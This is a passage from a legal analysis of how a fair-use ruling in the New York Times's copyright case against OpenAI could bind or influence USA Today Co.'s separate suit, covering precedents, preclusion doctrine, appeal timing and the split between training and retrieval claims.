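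USA Today Co. would need its own evidence on all of this. It might do better than the Times, helped by its licence with Perplexity and by regional papers' heavier loss of search traffic.

### The rulings from other courts

Each side can cite a court decision to Judge Stein, but none binds him. The publishers have the Third Circuit's decision of 29 September 2026 in the ROSS case. Williams reports that the appeals court, like the trial court, rejected fair use but distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI.

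The ROSS decision is awkward for OpenAI because ROSS lost even though its product did not repeat the text it had copied. Its users saw judges' opinions, not the Westlaw summaries. Statistics like OpenAI's on how rarely ChatGPT repeats articles would not have helped ROSS. But ROSS copied one company's work to replace that company's product, and OpenAI can fairly reply that people use ChatGPT for many things besides news.

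The California decisions favour OpenAI on training, but the judges disagreed about why. Judge Alsup compared the authors' fear of competing books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well, a comparison Judge Chhabria thought was wrong. The authors suing Meta lost for lack of evidence, but Chhabria warned that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. A publisher with good evidence that AI output dilutes the market for its work could therefore lose under Alsup's reasoning and win under Chhabria's.

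Neither California case involved retrieval. For the GPT-5.6 answers in the USA Today exhibit, they are of little help to either side.

### Whom the ruling would bind

A judgment normally binds only the parties to the case. The Supreme Court applied that rule in Taylor v. Sturgell (2008). An antique aircraft enthusiast had sued for government records about an old aeroplane and lost. His friend Brent Taylor then hired the same lawyer and sued for the same records. The Court held that the men's friendship and shared goal were not enough to bind Taylor to the first result. It allowed a few exceptions, including for someone who agrees to be bound or who sues as the loser's agent.

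Under that rule, USA Today Co. would be free to argue fair use from the beginning however the Times's case turned out, even though Rothwell Figg represents both. Neither joining the MDL nor an ordinary related-case assignment would change this. But the publishers could give up that freedom by agreeing to accept the ruling in return for a pause, and OpenAI might well ask them to.

The ruling would not be binding precedent either, because a trial judge's decision does not bind another judge, or even the same judge in a later case. It would still carry a lot of weight with Judge Stein. If he had recently decided that OpenAI's training on WebText was fair use, USA Today Co. would need to show him something new.

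### If OpenAI wins

If Judge Stein grants OpenAI's motion in full, USA Today Co. could still pursue its training claim, but over the same datasets and models, and probably before the same judge. OpenAI would ask for a quick ruling on the 83,266 WebText entries. The byline claim would probably fail if the training claim did, on the reasoning Judge Chhabria accepted in Meta's case.

The GPT-5.6 answers would help the publishers more. If the court rules that Browse was fair because it delivers facts, that ruling would not obviously cover an answer that prints an article's own paragraphs. The Times's case also contains mostly old work, and OpenAI has argued that nobody goes to ChatGPT for news from 1981. If the articles in USA Today Co.'s exhibit turn out to be recent, the company could reply that the exhibit concerns a recent model fetching recent work from its newspapers' websites.

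The Times would appeal to the Second Circuit, but it might have to wait. In Gelboim v. Bank of America (2015), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff in an MDL can appeal as soon as its own case is completely over. OpenAI's motion leaves claims about particular answers undecided, so a win on the motion might not end any of the larger cases. Judge Stein would then have to authorise an early appeal, as the trial judge did for ROSS in April 2025. The Third Circuit decided that appeal about 17 months later. In July, however, Judge Chhabria refused to let the authors suing Meta appeal early on one part of his ruling, according to Copyhype (2026).

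An appeal matters more to USA Today Co. than the ruling itself, because the Second Circuit's decisions bind every federal judge in Manhattan. If the Second Circuit upheld a ruling that training on news was fair use, the publishers would have to argue that their facts were different. If it reversed, their training claim would regain its strength. The publishers would not be parties to the appeal, but they could file an amicus brief.

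### If the publishers win

A ruling for the Times could help USA Today Co. directly, through a doctrine called non-mutual issue preclusion. A company that has fully litigated a question and lost can sometimes be stopped from raising it again, even against someone who wasn't in the first case. The Supreme Court allowed plaintiffs to use the doctrine in Parklane Hosiery v. Shore (1979). The Securities and Exchange Commission had already proved that the company misled its shareholders, and the Court let a shareholder rely on that finding in his own suit. OpenAI could not use a win over the Times in the same way, because USA Today Co. has not had a chance to litigate the question itself.

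The publishers would have to show that the question was identical in both cases, that OpenAI had a full and fair chance to litigate it, that the court actually decided it, and that the decision was necessary to a final judgment. OpenAI has litigated these cases for nearly three years with expensive lawyers, so it could not plausibly deny that it had that chance. The parties would mainly dispute whether the question was identical.

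A ruling against OpenAI might settle part of USA Today Co.'s case. OpenAI built WebText once and trained GPT-3 once, so if Judge Stein found that it had no transformative purpose in doing so, its purpose could hardly have been different for usatoday.com's pages than for the Times's. But he decides fair use by weighing four factors, and harm to the market for the Times is weak evidence of harm to the market for the Indianapolis Star. Most likely, USA Today Co. could rely on a few findings without defeating the whole fair use defence. It would still need to prove that it owned and registered the articles, that OpenAI copied them, and that it sued in time.

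OpenAI can also argue from fairness. In Parklane, the Court warned judges not to reward plaintiffs who could easily have joined the first case but waited to see who won, and USA Today Co. could have sued in 2024. The publishers might answer that they sued before any ruling on fair use, and that by October 2026 it was far too late to take part in the motions.

A ruling that OpenAI is liable would normally leave damages for a jury, and the decision would be provisional until final judgment. Before then, OpenAI could settle with the five news plaintiffs and ask the judge to withdraw the ruling as part of the deal. USA Today Co. could then quote the opinion as persuasive, if it still stood, but might be unable to stop OpenAI from arguing the issue again. OpenAI couldn't count on this, because the Second Circuit has sometimes treated a firm ruling as final enough to prevent a party from rearguing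 an issue.

OpenAI would also want to appeal early. It would need permission unless the judge ordered it to stop using a model or to destroy one, because companies can appeal an injunction immediately. After a final judgment, federal courts generally let others rely on the findings even while an appeal is pending, but those findings lose their effect if the Second Circuit reverses. A cautious judge might therefore make USA Today Co. wait for the appeal to be decided.

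### If training and retrieval come out differently

The briefs contain plenty of support for ruling separately on training and retrieval. The Justice Department defended only training, Wikimedia thinks the two deserve different answers, and Judge Alsup divided Anthropic's copying into lawful and unlawful parts. If Judge Stein rules on them separately, he will probably find training fair and at least some retrieval unfair. The reverse is possible but would be strange, since training is further from a newspaper's business.

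If the ruling split in the likely way, the WebText count in the USA Today suit would lose most of its value, and the age of the copying would matter much less. The suit would then concern answers from recent models. The publishers would need to show, article by article, what ChatGPT had fetched and printed, and whether they had registered the work early enough for statutory damages. The $250 million demand would be much harder to justify with a few thousand retrieved articles than with hundreds of thousands used in training.

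The effect of a ruling on retrieval would also depend on which company lost. The publishers brought their September motion on grounding against Microsoft alone, and USA Today Co. did not sue Microsoft. If the publishers win only that motion, USA Today Co. could not use the finding to stop OpenAI from contesting the issue. A successful motion against OpenAI, filed by the November deadline, would give USA Today Co. a finding it could use.

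OpenAI's own motion on Browse cannot easily fill that gap. If Judge Stein denies the motion, he will have decided only that a jury must look at the evidence, and a publisher outside the case could not rely on that. USA Today Co. would have to prove its own case first or wait for the trial, which Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) suggests could come in 2027.

A split ruling would probably reach the Second Circuit slowly, because neither side would have lost completely and the retrieval claims would still need a trial. Judge Stein could speed this up by sending the training question to the appeals court on its own. USA Today Co. might then spend a year or more negotiating or litigating over retrieval while the appeals judges decided whether its much larger training claim was worth anything.
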